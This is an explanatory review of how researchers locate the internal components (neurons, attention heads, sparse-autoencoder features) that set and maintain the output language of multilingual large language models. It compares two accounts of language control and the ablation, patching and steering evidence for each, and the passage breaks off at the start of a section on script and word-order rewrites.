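# How Large Language Models Control Which Language They Write In

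## What language control is and two accounts of what carries it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most models are trained on text that is heavily English but includes many other languages, so one model can answer in Hindi, Arabic or Spanish. Language control means selecting the language to write in and keeping to it until the output ends. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a network's behaviour by its internal parts, want to know which parts are responsible for language control.

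Language control is easiest to see when it fails. Someone asks in Hindi for the capital of India, "भारत की राजधानी क्या है?", and the model correctly answers New Delhi, but in English. Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LINGUAMAP*, tested two open models, Qwen-3-32B and BLOOM-7.1B, in six languages including Hindi, and found this failure in both. When they put the instruction in English and left the question in another language, Qwen's score on a general-knowledge test rose slightly, but the share of its replies in the right language fell from 45% to 8%.

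They also describe the opposite failure, in which the model replies in the right language but gets the answer wrong, even though it could probably answer the same question in English. Tamo and colleagues take the two failures as a sign that solving the task and controlling the language depend on distinct mechanisms. BLOOM's wrong answers only weakly support this, because BLOOM did badly on nearly everything and may simply lack the capacity to solve the tasks. The Qwen result is better evidence because one ability worked while the other failed in the same model.

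### Choosing a language, keeping to it, and being able to write it

In this literature, "control" covers several things, and two experiments can seem to disagree when they measured different ones. One is choosing the language of the answer. In the New Delhi example, the choice is already wrong at the first word. Another is keeping to that language and its script in every word that follows. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) uses the term "language confusion" both for replying in a language other than the one the user explicitly or implicitly asked for and for switching language partway through a reply. *OLA* (2026), a study of prompts that mix two languages, describes replies that start in the right language but switch mid-sentence, and a few that switch within a word.

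Keeping to a language includes keeping to its script, because many languages have more than one. Hindi normally uses the Devanagari script, but people also write it in Latin letters ("Bharat ki rajdhani kya hai?"), a practice called romanisation. A reply that starts in Devanagari and drifts into Latin letters is still in Hindi, but it has failed to keep to its script. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) tested starting in a script separately from continuing in it. They took a model about to write romanised Hindi and overwrote five of its internal components with the values those components have on Devanagari text. The output was in Devanagari 36% of the time when they did this for the first token only, and every time when they did it at every token. This suggests that the model sets its script again, at least in part, as it writes.

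The ability to write fluent Hindi is also separate from the ability to stay in Hindi, and a model can have the first but lack the second. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined cases where a token from another language appeared among Qwen3-8B's candidates for the next token. The wrong-language token was the top candidate in 57% of these cases, but a token in the right language was among the top three in 99%. The model had suitable words available but gave them too little probability.

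The reverse mistake, treating a loss of fluency as a loss of control, causes more trouble for experiments. If a researcher damages a part of the model that Hindi spelling depends on, the model may produce broken Hindi or fall back on English, and a language detector will count either as a loss of control. Language control requires fluency but does not include it, and few measures separate the two cleanly.

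Measured language confusion also depends on the scoring method. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) scores confusion per token, per line and per response. The response score mostly detects when a model chooses the wrong language, while the token score detects switches partway through. But the token score relies on Unicode, the standard that numbers every written character, and Unicode identifies a character's script, not its language. The token score would therefore miss an English word in a Spanish reply and count correct romanised Hindi as a departure from Hindi.

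### The parts of a model and the operations on them

Almost all of these models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and send it through a stack of layers. The vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to, is the residual stream. Leaving out a normalising step, one layer changes the vector *x* like this:

*x*(new) = *x* + attention(*x*) + feedforward(*x* + attention(*x*))

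*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, stresses that this is a sum. Each part's contribution is a separate term, so a researcher can remove or replace one.

The attention term comes from many attention heads, which move information between positions. For example, as the model prepares the first word of its answer, a head might carry over the information that the question was in Hindi. A feed-forward neuron works only at one position. It becomes active when the vector at that position matches some pattern, which might represent a Devanagari vowel sign, and then adds a fixed vector scaled by how active it is.

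Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers try to separate these with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations, its internal values on a given text, as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature and ideally stands for one thing, such as "this text is Hindi". The sum never matches the activations exactly, and Qian and Scherrer (2026) point out in *Language Defaults Before Content* that experiments on an autoencoder's features cannot detect whatever it fails to reconstruct. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) use "unit" for either a neuron or a feature, and "language-associated unit" for one that is active mainly on text in one language or a few.

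Suppose now that the model answers the Hindi question in Hindi, as it should. Ablation removes a part's contribution, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts. The researcher then checks whether the answer is still in Hindi. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside the network.

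In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on the Hindi question and saves the output of one head, then runs the model on the English translation and replaces that head's output with the saved one. If the answer comes out in Hindi, the head carried something that matters for the language. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "The Colosseum is in" and its Italian counterpart "Il Colosseo è dentro", which finds where the model stores the prompt's language but not where it stores its knowledge about Rome. A prompt and its reply are usually in the same language, so such a patch may transfer information about the prompt's language or the reply's.

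Steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the model writes. To steer a model towards Hindi, for example, researchers often subtract its average activation on English text from its average on Hindi text and multiply the difference by a strength they choose.

Other tools read the model's internal states without changing them. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to tell from an internal vector whether the text is, for example, Hindi. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to a vector from an earlier layer, which shows the word the model would produce if it stopped there. When Gurgurov and colleagues had Llama-2-13B respell the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the lens showed pieces of the word in Latin letters before the Devanagari ones appeared. Neither tool shows that the model uses the information it reveals. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav,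 2026) starts from the point that language can be easy to read from a model's internal states and still have little or no effect on what the model writes.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens it is

exp( −(1/*n*) × the sum of log *p*(token given all earlier tokens) ),

so a model that found every token certain would score 1, and worse predictions score higher. Experimenters often report the perplexity ratio, which is the perplexity after an intervention divided by the perplexity before it. A ratio of 2 on Hindi text means the model now predicts Hindi much worse. It does not say why. The model may have lost some of its Hindi, or it may now lean towards English, and both make the next Hindi word less likely.

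All of these operations except measuring perplexity need access to a model's internals, so the studies use open models. The models covered here range from 270 million to 70 billion parameters, well below the size of the largest commercial systems.

### Necessity, sufficiency and mediation

*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) defines a part as necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour requires it, and sufficient if the part can produce the behaviour alone. Heimersheim and Nanda test each property by patching in a different direction. Copying a part from the Hindi run into the English run tests whether it is sufficient to restore Hindi, while copying it from the English run into the Hindi run tests whether it is necessary for keeping the output in Hindi.

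Patching a head in and removing it can give different results. Suppose two heads can each turn the reply to Hindi on their own. Patching either into the English run makes the reply Hindi, so both look important. Removing either from the Hindi run changes nothing, because the other still produces Hindi, so both look useless. If the model instead needs both heads together, removing either one breaks the Hindi reply, but patching in only one has no effect.

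Real models contain something like the first circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which do little until another head is disrupted and then take over part of its function. In one study they cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so ablating the original head would have shown less than a third of its effect.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, set a stricter standard. They argue that a patching result identifies a control handle, meaning a place where intervening changes the output on average over the prompts tested. Showing that a part is necessary means establishing what would have happened on a particular prompt without it, which requires a model of what else stays fixed. Showing that it is the only mechanism also requires ruling out alternatives. They accept patching in both directions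 as a practical step towards showing necessity, so they disagree with Heimersheim and Nanda mostly about how strongly to word the result.

Ablation and patching also tend to err in opposite ways. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) collects earlier findings that ablation can understate a part's role and that patching can overstate it, since patching may flip the behaviour through a direction the undisturbed model never uses. Steering has the same weakness as patching. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, note that an added vector can push the network into states that no input would produce, so a researcher may learn how to control the model without learning how it works when left alone.

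Mediation concerns how much of an effect passes through a part. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) sets out the usual picture, in which the network is a graph of causes running from input to output and each component along the way is a mediator. Geiger and colleagues give the definitions. Change the input from *x* to *x*′ and record the output *Y*:

total effect = *Y*(*x*′) − *Y*(*x*)

indirect effect through *H* = *Y*(*x*, with *H* set to its value under *x*′) − *Y*(*x*)

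If the indirect effect equals the total effect, *H* mediates the effect completely. Let *x* be the English question and *x*′ the Hindi one, and let *Y* be the log-odds that the answer's first word is Hindi rather than English. Suppose *Y* is −4 for the English question and +4 for the Hindi one, a total effect of 8. If copying one head's value from the Hindi run into the English run raises *Y* to +2, the indirect effect is 6, and the head accounts for three quarters of the total effect.

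Complete mediation is easy to achieve if *H* is large enough. The whole residual stream after any given layer, taken at all positions, mediates everything, because all information from input to output must pass through it. Complete mediation is therefore informative only when *H* is small.

### The two accounts

The localised-abstraction account holds that a small, identifiable set of components represents language identity independently of script and wording, and sets the output language. On this view, the model contains something like a variable with the value "Hindi". Devanagari letters in the question, romanised Hindi words, or an English instruction to answer in Hindi can all set that value. The later layers then produce output in Hindi.

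Several results support this. Verma and colleagues trace the idea to earlier work in which researchers switched a model's output language by manipulating a fairly small group of neurons, mostly in the early and late layers. Tamo and colleagues locate control in the last layers. They corrected wrong-language replies from Qwen and BLOOM by retraining only those layers, which contain 3 to 5% of the parameters. Srivastav switched replies from English to Chinese or Spanish by adding a single direction at one layer.

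These results mostly show where language control is located. They are much weaker evidence about whether whatever is there represents Hindi itself or only Devanagari letters and common Hindi words. Srivastav's English–Spanish pair helps a little because the two languages share a script, so a pure script switch could not explain the effect, though a switch that responds to typically Spanish words still could.

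The surface-invariance account starts from that gap. It holds that control rests on many units that stay active when a text's surface form (its script, spelling, tokens and word order) changes, rather than on a single abstract component. Verma and colleagues suggest that language control is "mediated by robustness to surface variation rather than by a single, localized abstraction module". In their experiments, disabling neurons that stayed active when the words were shuffled did more damage than disabling neurons that did not. The account is also somewhat plausible because control spread over many such units would still work despite a typing error or an odd word order.

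Read charitably, the phrase means that the mediators are units that happen to be robust. It can't be literally right, because robustness is a property of components, and only a component can mediate in Geiger and colleagues' sense. Loose wording like this is common. When Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, about half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supported, and "mediates" was among the verbs they had in mind.

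The claim that no single module controls language also applies only to the components that were tested. Verma and colleagues examined feed-forward neurons and the SAE features derived from them, and they list attention heads among the things they did not examine. They report that their interventions did not isolate a small set of neurons that selectively controls deeper linguistic structure. A compact set of heads could exist without contradicting their results. Gurgurov and colleagues studied heads rather than neurons, and they allow that neurons may compute the signal that the heads pass on.

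### Few or many, abstract or tied to surface form

The two accounts differ on how many components carry language control and what those components respond to. According to the localised-abstraction account, a few components carry control, and they respond to the language. According to the surface-invariance account, control is spread across many components that respond to something that stays the same when the surface form changes.

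The two accounts differ less than they seem to about what the components respond to. A component that represents the language Hindi, rather than a script, has to stay active when the script changes. So finding that the important units stay active across scripts is no evidence against a localised abstraction. Finding that there are many important units, and that no small group of them can control the output language on its own, would count against it.

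Invariance is also a weaker property than abstraction. A neuron that detects Devanagari letters stays active when the words are shuffled, because the letters are all still there, but stops responding when the text is romanised, so it would be misleading to call it invariant based on the shuffling test alone. A unit can also stay active through every rewrite for reasons unrelated to language. One that responds to the idea of a capital city is active on the Hindi question in both scripts, and equally on the English translation. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, found that a Serbian sentence activates many of the same SAE features in Cyrillic as in Latin letters, and interprets this overlap as shared meaning. A unit for Hindi would have to stay active across Hindi's scripts and be inactive on English.

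The meaning of "few" depends on whether one counts directions or SAE features. Qian and Scherrer found a signal for English in the middle layers that behaves like a single direction when they intervene on it, but no small set of SAE features reproduces its effect.

Keeping the questions apart gives four combinations. The table works out what each predicts for Hindi, and the predictions are idealised.

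| What carries control | Change of script | Ablation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few components, abstract | The same few components matter for Devanagari and romanised Hindi | Removing them turns Hindi replies into fluent English ones, whichever script the question uses | A vector made from Devanagari text also produces Hindi when the conversation is romanised |
| Few components, tied to surface form | A different small set matters for each script | Removing the Devanagari set stops replies in Devanagari and leaves romanised Hindi alone | The vector produces Devanagari, possibly in Marathi, which uses the same script |
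| Many units, invariant | Most of the units that matter are the same in both scripts | Removing a few does little; damage builds up with the number removed, in both scripts | The vector works in both scripts, as a push spread over many units |
| Many units, tied to surface form | Almost all of the units that matter are different | Damage builds up gradually, in one script only | The vector works only in the script it came from |

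A small component that is itself invariant, in the top row, would fit the localised-abstraction account and also show the robustness central to the surface-invariance account. Something like this exists for script. The five components in Gurgurov and colleagues' experiment were attention heads, and heads they had located using Hindi and Arabic also switched the script in most of five further languages, including Russian, Greek and Japanese. These heads are few and work largely regardless of language, but they carry the choice of script, so they are not a variable for Hindi.

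That compactness also held only for output in non-Latin scripts, which depended on a few heads, while output in Latin letters came from small contributions throughout the model. A single model may therefore belong in different rows of the table for different languages. The components with the most influence also may not be the invariant ones. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) selected heads by each criterion and got different heads, though it studied abstract concepts rather than languages.

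Some columns are more informative than others. Steering gives some evidence about whether control follows the script but very little about the number of components, since a single added vector can substitute for the combined output of one head or of a thousand neurons. Ablation gives better evidence about number, but backup components make the results harder to interpret. A model with one small language component and a few good backups would be little affected by the first removal, and so would look like a model with many components. The output that replaces the Hindi also matters. Srivastav found that removing the language direction at the last layer from a model answering in Chinese switched most of its output to English, so a model that has lost its choice of language may still write good English. Broken Hindi would instead suggest that the ablation had damaged the model's ability to write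 the language.

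## Neurons that respond to one language and what happens when they are switched

The simplest part of a model that might control language is a neuron that fires on text in only one language, such as Hindi. Multilingual models contain thousands of neurons that behave roughly like this. When researchers switch off the neurons for a language, the model often gets worse at that language, and when they force those neurons on, the model often starts writing in it. These experiments are the strongest neuron-level evidence for the localised-abstraction account.

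### Scoring a neuron's preference for a language

The standard score is language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Language-Specific Neurons*. It counts a neuron as firing whenever its activation is above zero, regardless of how large the activation is.

The first step is to run the model on text in each language and count. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language. For one neuron, let *p*(*k*) be the fraction of tokens in language *k* on which it fires. Dividing each fraction by the sum over all *L* languages gives values that add up to 1:

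*q*(*k*) = *p*(*k*) / (*p*(1) + *p*(2) + … + *p*(*L*))

The score is the entropy of these values:

LAPE = −( *q*(1) log *q*(1) + *q*(2) log *q*(2) + … + *q*(*L*) log *q*(*L*) )

A neuron's entropy is low when it fires almost only on one language and high when it fires evenly across languages. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

For example, a neuron might fire on 40% of Hindi tokens and 1% of tokens in each of English, French and Chinese. These fractions add up to 0.43, and dividing each by that sum gives a *q* of 0.93 for Hindi and 0.023 for each of the others. Hindi contributes 0.07 to the entropy and the other three contribute 0.087 each, for a total of about 0.33 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). A neuron that fires equally often on all four languages has an entropy of log 4, or 1.39 nats, the maximum for four languages.

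Because of the division, the score doesn't measure how often the neuron fires overall. A neuron that fires on 0.4% of Hindi tokens and 0.01% of the others also gets 0.33, though it rarely fires at all. Tang and colleagues therefore also required a neuron to fire often on at least one language. They set the cutoff at the 95th percentile of all firing rates, which was 0.515 in the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, so the Hindi neuron would have failed. A neuron counts towards every language on which it passes the cutoff, so two languages such as Chinese and Japanese can share one.

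### Switching the neurons off and forcing them on

Tang and colleagues worked mainly with LLaMA-2, whose training text is about 90% English, and BLOOM, which has a more even mix. In LLaMA-2-70B, the lowest 1% was about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons. English had 836 of them, while each of the other six languages had roughly 5,000 to 6,000. About 7,000 of the 23,000 were in the second layer, layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and the last four layers had more than 1,000 each. Tang and colleagues suggest that the early layers convert each language into a shared representation and the last layers convert it back into words. But BLOOM-7B has almost no such neurons in its first 20 layers, so the early cluster isn't a general feature of multilingual models.

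They then set the neurons for one language to zero, had LLaMA-2-70B answer general questions, and asked GPT-4 to score the answers from 1 to 10. These are the scores for four of the languages:

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese answers | Japanese answers | French answers | Spanish answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random neurons | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
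| Japanese | 3.21 | 1.84 | 3.69 | 3.07 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

Removing random neurons made almost no difference, and performance in each language fell most without that language's own neurons. However, French did nearly as badly without the Spanish neurons (2.57) as without the French ones (2.50). The method seems to have found neurons for something the two languages share, which could be vocabulary, spelling or grammar.

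A single quality score also can't separate a loss of language control from a loss of fluency. One reply that Tang and colleagues print is more informative. They switched off LLaMA-2-70B's neurons for Simplified Chinese and asked it a question in Simplified Chinese. It answered in Traditional characters, the older script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, with an English sentence in the middle and Latin letters inside the Chinese name for Mount Everest. This is only one reply, but the model mostly kept to Chinese and changed script, which is what one would expect if many of the "Chinese" neurons respond to simplified characters.

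Forcing the neurons on had a clearer effect on language choice. LLaMA-2 often answers in English when the question is in another language. When Tang and colleagues raised the activations of the neurons for the question's language to their averages for that language, the share of replies in the right language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian, from 60% to 97% for Vietnamese and from 73% to 90% for French. Quality scores stayed about the same or rose slightly, except for a small drop in Vietnamese.

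Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, instead chose neurons by how well their output separated texts in one language from the rest. For German, for example, they averaged each neuron's output over each of 3,000 texts (500 in each of six languages), ranked the texts by that output, and calculated the average precision, which is close to 1 if all the German texts come first. They kept the 1,000 neurons with the highest precision and the 1,000 with the lowest, whose output drops on German. These neurons were mostly in the first and last few layers. In XGLM-564M, no two languages shared more than 5% of them. The scoring method partly explains the small overlap, because a neuron that is active on both Chinese and Japanese scores poorly for both.

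To test the neurons, the researchers gave each model an empty prompt and fixed all 2,000 neurons at their median values for one language. Averaged over the six languages, the share of texts in the chosen language rose from 9% to 88% in XGLM-564M and from 12% to 93% in BLOOM-1.7B, but only from 15% to 36% in Llama-2-7B. Neurons whose activity falls for a language were as important as those whose activity rises. In BLOOM, fixing only the top 1,000 Chinese neurons (those that rise) produced Chinese 1% of the time, while fixing only the bottom 1,000 (those that fall) produced it 89% of the time.

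Their translation experiments come closer to testing control. The prompt, "Translate an English sentence into a target language", doesn't name the language. Forcing on the German neurons in Llama-2-7B raised German output from 0% to 66%, and raised BLEU, a 0–100 measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 2.6 to 17.7. XGLM and BLOOM often changed language without translating. XGLM tended to write the word "Deutsch" when its German neurons were forced on, which suggests that some of these neurons promote German words, or words about German, rather than set the language of the task.

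When the prompt did name a language, forcing on the neurons for another one usually had little effect. When asked to translate into German, Llama-2-7B wrote in French, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese at most 3% of the time, whichever neurons were forced on. The exception was that when the prompt asked for Japanese, forcing on the Chinese neurons made the model write in Chinese 96% of the time. The localised-abstraction account doesn't easily explain the usual result, because if these neurons held the model's choice of language, overwriting them should have overridden the prompt. Kojima and colleagues suggest that naming German activates the German neurons, which then cancel out the forced ones. They didn't switch off the German neurons at the same time, so their experiment can't distinguish this explanation from control by some other part of the model.

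### More languages and newer models

In *Language Arithmetics* (2025), an earlier study with the same first author as *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues did switch off one language while turning on another. They used LAPE to find neurons for 21 languages in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and two sizes of Aya-Expanse, a model built for multilingual use. The neurons were mostly in the later layers of all four models, and in Llama-3.1 they were concentrated in layers 17 to 28. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) found a similar pattern in instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests, and proposes that this training moves early processing of the input into a shared representation. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1, Mistral-Nemo and BLOOM show the pattern without instruction tuning.

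For their main test, they asked Llama-3.1 six everyday questions, such as "What is your name?", in each language and tried to make it answer in each of the others. They added the usual values of the target language's neurons on that language to the neurons' activations, rather than replacing the activations. This worked 43% of the time with the 5% of neurons that scored lowest on LAPE, and 55% of the time when they also set the neurons for the question's language to zero. The improvement supports Kojima and colleagues' idea that the two sets of neurons compete. The intervention failed more often for languages that are probably rarer in the training data.

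Gurgurov and colleagues also put 70 English questions to Llama-3.1 while switching off the neurons for one major language after another. With the English neurons off, a few replies came out in Spanish, French or Russian. With French off as well, the replies moved mainly to Russian. When Spanish, Italian and Portuguese were also off, more replies came in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. When German, Russian and Arabic were off too, the replies shifted to Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese. Some English, French and Spanish replies persisted. They call this shift to other languages a fall-back mechanism.

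The fall-back looks like what the localised-abstraction account predicts. The model loses its first choice of language but can still choose and write another. But setting the neurons to zero wasn't enough to cause the fall-back. Gurgurov and colleagues had to set them to −1 in Llama-3.1 and to −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo. Llama-3.1's activation function, *x*/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), never goes below about −0.28. If they set the value directly after that function, as their description suggests, no text could produce a value of −1. The intervention therefore did more than remove the neurons' effect. It pushed the model away from English, and the fall-back shows which language the model writes under that push.

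Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, turned LAPE neurons up rather than off, in 18 languages and six models. They report an average success rate above 90% in shifting the model to another language. Their measure is easy to misread, though. For a sentence such as "Dublin is the capital city of …", they compared the log-probability of the answer in the target language with that of the answer in the original language:

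*d* = log *p*(answer in target language) − log *p*(answer in original language)

An item counts as a success if *d* goes up at all. Raising the probability of a Chinese answer from one in a million to two in a million would count as a full success if nothing else changed, even though the model would still answer in English. For Indonesian and Malay, which are very similar, the score was only around 50% in most models.

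In one control on Indonesian sentences, the English neurons were set to zero to deactivate them, but *d* moved towards English on 100% of items in Gemma2-2B. This is likely because English neurons have slightly negative activations on Indonesian text, so setting them to zero raises their activations.

Their translation results reveal more about what the neurons do. In SeaLLMs-v3-7B, a model for Southeast Asian languages, amplifying the French neurons raised BLEU from 0.3 to 25 when the prompt asked for a translation into "the target language". When the prompt named French, BLEU fell slightly, from 30.5 to 29.1. The model could already translate into French, and amplifying the neurons made it choose French when the prompt didn't specify a language. The pattern matches Kojima and colleagues' results and is good evidence that these neurons influence which language the model chooses. It also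 shows that naming the language in the prompt can work just as well as changing the neurons.

### Cases where switching the neurons did little

In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) found that turning up a language's neurons did not consistently improve a model's performance on tasks in that language. If the neurons held the model's competence in the language, this should have helped. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo on a task in English, then tested them in languages such as Hindi, Urdu and Vietnamese with the neurons for the test language set to their typical values. In one case, setting Llama-3.1's LAPE neurons for Chinese to their average on Chinese text reduced the share of exactly correct answers to Chinese questions from 56% to 10%. Fine-tuning only the language neurons didn't help either, and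 fine-tuning random neurons gave similar results.

Gurgurov and colleagues report gains on similar tasks and credit their gentler method, which adds to activations rather than replacing them. Some of those gains are hard to interpret. On a three-way inference test, Llama-3.1 started at 13% in Urdu, far below the 33% it would get by guessing, so it must often have failed to give a valid answer. Adding to the activations of nearly any language's neurons raised its Urdu score, which looks more like a change in answer format than better Urdu.

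These failures matter less for language control, because the neurons could affect which language the model writes in without affecting how well it does a task. A more direct challenge is that switching off LAPE neurons sometimes has almost no effect. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) set them to zero in LLaMA-2-7B. Accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test rose from 37.2% to 38.3% without the Vietnamese neurons, and accuracy on an English knowledge test stayed at 45.8% without the English ones. Switching off the same number of random neurons did more harm. Le and Li conclude that a neuron can prefer a language without being necessary for it.

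Both tests were multiple choice, so the model never had to write a sentence in Vietnamese. Le and Li also had the model answer open questions, and its score for Chinese rose slightly when they switched off the Chinese neurons. This conflicts with what Tang and colleagues found in the 70B model. But the 7B model's answers were poor to begin with (2.4 out of 10 for Chinese), so any damage would be hard to measure.

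Le and Li's method traces each output back through the network to estimate how much each neuron contributed to it. It then selects neurons whose contributions are unusually heavy-tailed in one language, meaning near their average on most texts and extreme on a few. Removing the Vietnamese neurons cut the Vietnamese reading score to 22.3%, which is below chance. But it also cut the English score from 45.8% to 35.2%, and removing the English neurons cut it about as much, to 34.8%. The selected neurons are clearly important, but many don't seem to be specific to one language.

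LAPE's reliance on zero is part of the problem. Mondal and colleagues argue that setting a neuron to zero does not truly switch it off, because negative activations can also carry information. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) supports this argument. Only about a quarter of activations across the neurons and languages in its experiments were above zero, so setting a neuron to zero usually raises its activation.

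That study selects neurons by comparing the whole distribution of a neuron's activations in each language. For two languages with densities *f* and *g*, the overlap is

overlap = ∫ min( *f*(*v*), *g*(*v*) ) d*v*

which is 1 if the neuron behaves identically on both and 0 if its values never coincide. The method picks neurons for which one language, or a small group, overlaps little with all the others. This finds neurons that LAPE misses, such as one whose activation is always negative but much more so on English.

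The difference was greatest for English. LAPE found 61 English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Changing them switched output from another language to English 97% of the time, but switched English output to another chosen language only 1% of the time. Changing a set of 68 English neurons with negative average activations on English switched English output to the chosen language 76% of the time. The neurons LAPE found were therefore almost sufficient for producing English, but they didn't include the ones that mattered most for switching from English to another language.

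Changing the neurons found by the new method also did much more targeted damage than changing LAPE's. Replacing the values of its English neurons with their averages on other languages raised log perplexity on English text by 1.47, which multiplies perplexity by about 4.3. Doing the same to LAPE's English neurons had no measurable effect. Across seven languages, log perplexity rose by an average of 1.2 for the language whose neurons were changed and 0.006 for the others. Moving random neurons by the same number of standard deviations raised log perplexity by only 0.013. This control is better than the usual one of zeroing random neurons, because it rules out the possibility that the effect came only from how far the neurons were moved. At least in this model, small sets of neurons matter for one language and very little for others.

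### Hindi, Devanagari or a shared alphabet

These results don't show that the neurons represent a language. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) notes that LAPE identifies where selective units are and whether their activity correlates with language. A neuron selective for Hindi could be responding to Devanagari letters, common Hindi words, or topics that come up often in Hindi Wikipedia.

Suppose one neuron fires on 40% of tokens in Devanagari, whatever the language, and another fires on 40% of tokens in Hindi, whatever the script. If the sample contains English, French, Chinese, and Hindi in its usual script, both neurons fire on 40% of the Hindi tokens and 1% of the tokens in each other language, so both score 0.33. Adding Marathi, which also uses Devanagari, gives them different scores. The script neuron fires on 40% of tokens in both Hindi and Marathi and scores 0.86, while the Hindi neuron scores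 0.43.

LAPE's results therefore depend on which languages are in the sample, as Mondal and colleagues note. Their 16 languages include both Hindi and Marathi, which are written in Devanagari. Among Gurgurov and colleagues' 21, Hindi, Russian, Arabic, Korean and Tibetan are each the only language in its script, so a neuron that responds to the script would look the same as one that responds to the language. The rest, apart from Chinese and Japanese, use the Latin alphabet, so the 337 neurons found for Italian in Llama-3.1 can't simply be responding to the script, though they could be responding to Italian spellings. Applying LAPE to romanised text, as Verma and colleagues did, separates script from language more directly.

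Chinese and Japanese share many characters, and their neurons overlap in several of these studies. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* found that in Llama-3.1, the neurons it assigned to Chinese alone had almost no effect on Chinese, while 232 neurons it assigned to Chinese and Japanese together had a large effect on both. Yet the model can write Chinese without slipping into Japanese. If the study selected the right neurons, this ability doesn't come from a set of feed-forward neurons dedicated to Chinese. The model might identify Chinese from a combination of active shared neurons and inactive Japanese-only ones, or the distinction might be made in parts that the study didn't examine, such as attention heads.

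### How many neurons, and what sets them

The researchers also choose the sizes of these sets, so the sizes are not a finding about the model. Kojima and colleagues chose to take 2,000 neurons per language, and Tang and colleagues chose to take 1% of the network. Even comparisons between languages can change with the cutoff. When Gurgurov and colleagues took the lowest 1% of LAPE scores in Llama-3.1, Hindi had 781 neurons and Danish had 431. When they took the lowest 5%, Hindi had 3,199 and Danish had 3,344. Their conclusion that languages in non-Latin scripts have more dedicated neurons therefore depends partly on a strict cutoff. Even at the 1% cutoff, Maltese, which is written in Latin script, has more than Russian, Arabic or Korean.

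The choice of method matters as much as the cutoff. Mondal and colleagues compared LAPE with a method that selects neurons by their highest activations, and the two selected largely different neurons. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) ranked neurons by how much they affect the model's loss and compared English with Chinese. Only the Chinese neurons could be reliably localised, and a different ranking method reversed the result. Selecting neurons that prefer one language can also leave out neurons that are important for many languages. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) identified neurons that move a model's internal states between regions associated with different languages, and many of these neurons were not specific to any language.

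All of the successful interventions changed dozens, hundreds or thousands of neurons at once. Together, these neurons are enough to change the output language under the conditions tested, but none of the studies found a single neuron that sets it. The effect also tends to grow gradually as more neurons are changed. In Gurgurov and colleagues' forcing test, success rose from 42% with the lowest 1% of neurons to 48%, 52%, 55% and 55% as they increased the share to 5%. Kojima and colleagues found that the chosen language became more likely as they forced more neurons, until the text began to degrade somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000. Gradual growth fits many small contributions better than control by a single neuron, although averaging over many languages could hide sudden jumps in individual ones.

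A compact controller could still exist. Many of these neurons are in the last layers, close to the output, where each may do little more than make certain German words more likely. A small component earlier in the network could normally switch them all on together. Forcing the neurons on bypasses any such component, so it would produce German whether or not the component exists.

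## Rewriting the same text in another script or word order

Rewriting Hindi text in another script can show whether a Hindi neuron responds to the language or only to its letters. Verma and colleagues tested this in four models (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B). They changed only the script or only the word order of the same sentences, selected the language-associated units again from scratch, and compared the new set with the original. A unit that represents Hindi itself should appear in both sets after either change, whereas a unit that detects Devanagari should appear in both only when the word order changes.

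### Selecting the units twice and comparing the sets

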